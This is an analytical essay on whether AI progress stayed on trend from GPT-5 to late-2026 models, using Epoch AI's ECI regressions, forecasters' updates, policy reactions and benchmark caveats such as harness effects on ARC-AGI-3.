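Five reasoning models, from o1-mini to o3-pro, had set records on the ECI before GPT-5. A line through their scores rises by 14.4 points a year and reaches 150.5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5's release date. For these models s is 1.26 and the square root in the formula is 1.36, so the half-width is 2.35 × 1.26 × 1.36, or 4.0 points. GPT-5 scored 150.0, within the predicted range of 146.5 to 154.5.

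This is a reconstruction because it uses scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026. Epoch AI's own line gives almost the same value for that day, 150.1, but that value isn't a forecast because the line was fitted to data that included GPT-5 and seven later models. GPT-5's score is 150 by definition, but the scores of the earlier models could still have placed the line well above or below it.

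However, the interval of 8 points is a weak test because it covers almost seven months of progress at the trend's rate. A model no better than o3-pro would also have fallen inside it. GPT-5's score is what one would expect from steady progress, but five earlier models are too few to rule out a moderate slowdown.

The comparison with the previous year is harder to reconcile with a slowdown. In August 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the index with 130 points, so the frontier had gained 20 points in a year. Part of that gain was the jump that came with reasoning models, which Epoch AI estimates at 4.7 points. The remaining gain of about 15 points is still much more than the yearly rate before 2024.

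Wildeford had also used a model to predict the 50% time horizon METR would find for GPT-5. His forecast was 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 4.4 hours, and METR found 2 hours 17 minutes. He concluded that progress was on trend and kept his median date for AGI at 2033. He also thought the result was strong evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning would produce extremely rapid progress, because in that case GPT-5 should have made a leap. One reader replied that an on-trend result should make a forecaster more certain of the pace, even if it doesn't change the central estimate.

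### How far one release should move a forecast

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) used much the same evidence but predicted slower progress. Its author, Ryan Greenblatt, lowered his estimate of the probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

He didn't think progress had slowed. By his estimate, METR's time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. But at the start of the year he had thought a much larger jump was plausible, perhaps to eight hours by August, and it hadn't happened.

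An on-trend model can change a forecast substantially even if the fitted slope stays the same. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance of very fast progress and a 70% chance of steady progress, and that an on-trend score is five times as likely if progress is steady. After an on-trend score, the odds of very fast progress go from 30:70 to 30:350, so its probability falls to about 8%.

One commenter asked whether Greenblatt had put too much weight on a single model, since OpenAI might have wanted GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than impressive. He replied that most of his update came from 2025 as a whole and that the launch had only prompted him to write it up. A longer record is a better basis for changing a forecast than one release, particularly one OpenAI knew was weaker than its best internal model.

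Later results don't settle whether he went too far. He expected a doubling time of around 170 days over the next two years. Starting from METR's revised estimate of 214 minutes for GPT-5, that rate gives about 7.5 hours by the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR estimated between about seven and 12 hours for that model, depending on which tasks it counted.

### What GPT-5 changed in Washington

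Two days after GPT-5's launch, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong" and that AGI was overhyped. Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, wrote that people in Washington were already discussing what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure", although he didn't consider it a failure himself. Both posts, quoted in Obsolete, are good evidence that the disappointment reached people concerned with policy. It is less clear that GPT-5 changed anyone's mind, because Sacks may have thought the same a week earlier.

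The evidence for an effect on decisions is much weaker. GPT-5's launch can't have caused the US to change its policy on Nvidia selling H20 chips to China, though it may have made the change easier to defend. Obsolete reports that Trump's decision to allow the sales came shortly after Sacks's post, but Nvidia had announced in mid-July, more than three weeks before GPT-5 came out, that the US government had promised to grant the licences.

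The Financial Times also quoted a think-tank researcher on the administration's efforts to help other countries adopt American AI. The researcher thought the policy was "likely" due to a different belief about the chance of a sudden takeoff to AGI. This is an outsider's guess about motives, and the quote doesn't attribute the belief to GPT-5.

The newspaper also gave a one-sided impression of Miles Brundage's view. It quoted Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, as saying that people would naturally focus more on applications than on AGI, but left out his next remark, that the technology was still progressing very rapidly. After he complained, the newspaper updated the article, according to Obsolete, but didn't mention the change in a correction.

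### GPT-6 Astra and the opposite reaction

GPT-6 Astra's launch drew attention to how far AI had come. Most of that attention went to OpenAI's claim about AGI, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reported 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, and 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

Epoch AI initially gave Astra an ECI score of 167. The trend through the 13 reasoning models that had set records up to June 2026 reaches 165.3 on Astra's release date, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Astra was 1.7 points above the trend, or about six weeks ahead of it. It scored 17 points more than GPT-5, the leader a year earlier. That was a smaller yearly gain than GPT-5's, even though Astra was celebrated and GPT-5 was seen as disappointing.

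The half-width formula gives a narrower interval here, from 162.9 to 167.7, because it treats the scores as exact, whereas Epoch AI repeated the fit with 500 alternative sets of scores to allow for errors in the index. Astra falls inside both intervals.

Adding Astra to the 13 earlier models raises the slope from 14.2 to about 14.5 points a year, an increase of just under 0.4. The increase depends on the model's leverage, which measures how strongly a single point pulls on a fitted line. A point at either end of the period has more leverage than one in the middle, much as a person at the end of a seesaw has more effect than one near the pivot:

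leverage = 1/n + d²/S

In this formula, n, d and S include the new model. Astra's leverage is 0.27, compared with an average of 0.14 for the 14 models. Adding Astra therefore moves the line at its release date from 165.3 to just under 165.8, which is 27% of the way from the old prediction to Astra's score.

Even with this high leverage, one model can't change the slope much. Each point that Astra scored above the trend adds about 0.2 points a year to the slope. Astra would have needed a score of about 192 to raise the slope to 20. The scatter of the earlier models alone leaves the slope uncertain by about 1.1 points a year in either direction, three times as much as Astra changed it.

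Epoch AI has since re-estimated the index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 points instead of 167. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, has 162, up from 161.1 in the September data. With Astra at 166 and the other scores unchanged, the slope rises by less than 0.2. A proper recalculation would take every score from the same edition of the index, because a one-point change in Astra's score matters more to this calculation than anything in the debate about its launch.

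### Why one test can leap while the index doesn't

ARC-AGI-3 went from nearly impossible for AI to nearly solved in six months. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that the best score was 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026 and 30.2% in July, when Claude Opus 5 appeared. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports two results for Astra from the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

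The scores differ because of the harness, the software that presents tasks to a model and manages what information it keeps between steps. The foundation got the lower score with a standard harness that works the same way for every developer's model, and the higher score with a harness that has memory-management features designed by OpenAI. Comparisons with other models should use the lower score, but the higher one may better show a customer what Astra can do with OpenAI's own tools.

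On the standard harness, Astra scored 32.5 percentage points higher than Claude Opus 5. Switching Astra to the other harness added another 37.2 points. Someone who compared Claude Opus 5's 30.2% with Astra's 99.9% would have attributed the whole difference to the model.

A test score can rise by 32.5 points while the ECI stays close to its trend, because under the ECI's formula, scores climb fastest in the middle of a test's range. On a test with a slope of 0.25, a model needs a lead of only about 5.4 ECI points to score 63% where another scores 30%. Claude Opus 5 and Astra were that far apart on Epoch AI's first estimate, a gap equal to less than five months of progress at the trend's rate.

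Ordinary progress probably can't explain the earlier part of the rise. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.5%, was 6.6 ECI points behind Claude Opus 5. On the same curve, a 6.6-point gain would have raised the score to less than 3%, not to 30%. Developers may have found a technique that suits this kind of puzzle, or the test may not follow the formula.

The index can also miss an important change, because averaging can hide a large gain in one field. In Lee's separate scores, Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but got 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Saturation hides gains too, since even a model much better than Astra could score at most 2 percentage points higher on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

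An index of benchmark scores also misses gains in speed. OpenAI reports that Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, roughly half the 75 minutes or so that GPT-5.6 Sol took. The index would include only the rise in score, from 65.7% to 72.6%.

Some achievements don't appear in ordinary benchmarks because the people who write the questions need to know the answers. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. If the proof stands, AI's value to mathematicians could have changed greatly without much effect on the ECI. The index is good evidence of average performance on its tests, but an on-trend score doesn't rule out an important advance.

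### The strongest models of November 2026

Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, is harder to fit to the trend. Epoch AI gave it a record 174 points and noted that the trend before Astra would have predicted a lower score.

| Model | ECI score | Trend value | 90% interval | Gain over the leader a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150 | 150.5 | 146.5–154.5 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 165.3 | 162.0–170.8 | 17 |
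| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 167.9 | 164.4–173.9 | 24 |

The old trend wouldn't reach 174 until the middle of April 2027, so Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of it. Its score was at the edge of the interval. GPT-6.2 Astra, released eight days later, matched it on the ECI, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. By then the top of the interval had risen to 174.3, so the same score fell just inside. That difference isn't important, because a score near the edge is mild evidence of a change whether it falls just inside or just outside.

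The yearly comparison has a similar weakness. A year before GPT-6.2 Astra's release, GPT-5 Pro led with 150.3 points, which makes the gain about 24. Gemini 3 Pro took the lead the next day with 153.1, so if OpenAI had launched Astra a day later, the gain would have been 21.

The trend values in the table come from the old version of the ECI, but Epoch AI switched to a new statistical model, described in Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026), five days before Fable 5.2 came out. If the switch moved scores by only about a point, as in the known revisions to Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5.2 would still be well above the trend line. A larger shift at the top of the scale could account for much of that gap.

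Other measures rank the two November models differently. Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored three points lower. On Agents' Last Exam, the test of professional work, OpenAI reported that its own model scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost. But Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) also reports OpenAI's caveat that Fable 5.2's published results leave out nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. The direction of any bias depends on how Fable 5.2 would have done on those tasks.

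Adding Fable 5.2 alone to the 13 earlier models raises the slope from 14.2 to 15.6 points a year. Adding Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra as well, at Lee's scores, lowers it to 15.1. Comparing only GPT-6 Astra with Fable 5.2 would repeat the mistake of judging the pace by ChatGPT and GPT-4. It would show a gain of 8 points in 67 days, or 44 points a year.

Two facts make the high score worth taking more seriously than an isolated surprise. Four days before Fable 5.2 came out, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and a faster pace should eventually produce models above the old trend line. OpenAI's equal score also makes an error specific to one company's model less likely, though a fault in the new edition of the index could have affected both scores.

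The frontier in mid-April 2027 will help to show what happened:

- If it is still at about 174, the November models arrived early and the old trend has caught up.
- If it is at about 180, there was a single jump and progress then continued at the old rate.
- If the pace has risen to 20 points a year since November, it will be at about 183.

Scores with errors of 3 points would probably be precise enough to tell the lowest of these outcomes from the highest. Telling a single jump from a lasting acceleration would take at least another year of releases.

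A score of 174 also doesn't settle which model suits a particular user, and Mowshowitz kept preferring Claude Opus 5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Signs of a wrong reading

A comparison is suspect if the older model was chosen to fit the conclusion. If someone compares GPT-5 with Grok 4 to argue that progress has stopped, they should also compare GPT-4 with its closest predecessor, not with GPT-3.

Version names are also a poor measure of progress. On the later ECI scores, GPT-6 Astra was 4 points above GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6.2 Astra was about 8 points above GPT-6 Astra, even though only the smaller gain came with a new whole number.

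One test shouldn't stand for AI as a whole, whether the result is spectacular or disappointing. Astra scored 99.9% on the ARC Prize Foundation's test, but the foundation said it wasn't claiming that Astra was AGI. Steady progress on the ECI was compatible with GPT-5 failing to beat Grok 4 on abstract puzzles.

A launch-day verdict may also change within a week. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* relayed an early assessment that Astra performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index. By 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra 6 points ahead of Sol and level with Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis had introduced a new version of the index two days earlier, which may explain the difference.

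A model's published score can change while the model stays the same. Artificial Analysis scored Astra at 53 points in September and later listed it at 57. Fable 5.2's score of 65 is a gain of 12 points over the September figure, but 8 over the later one.
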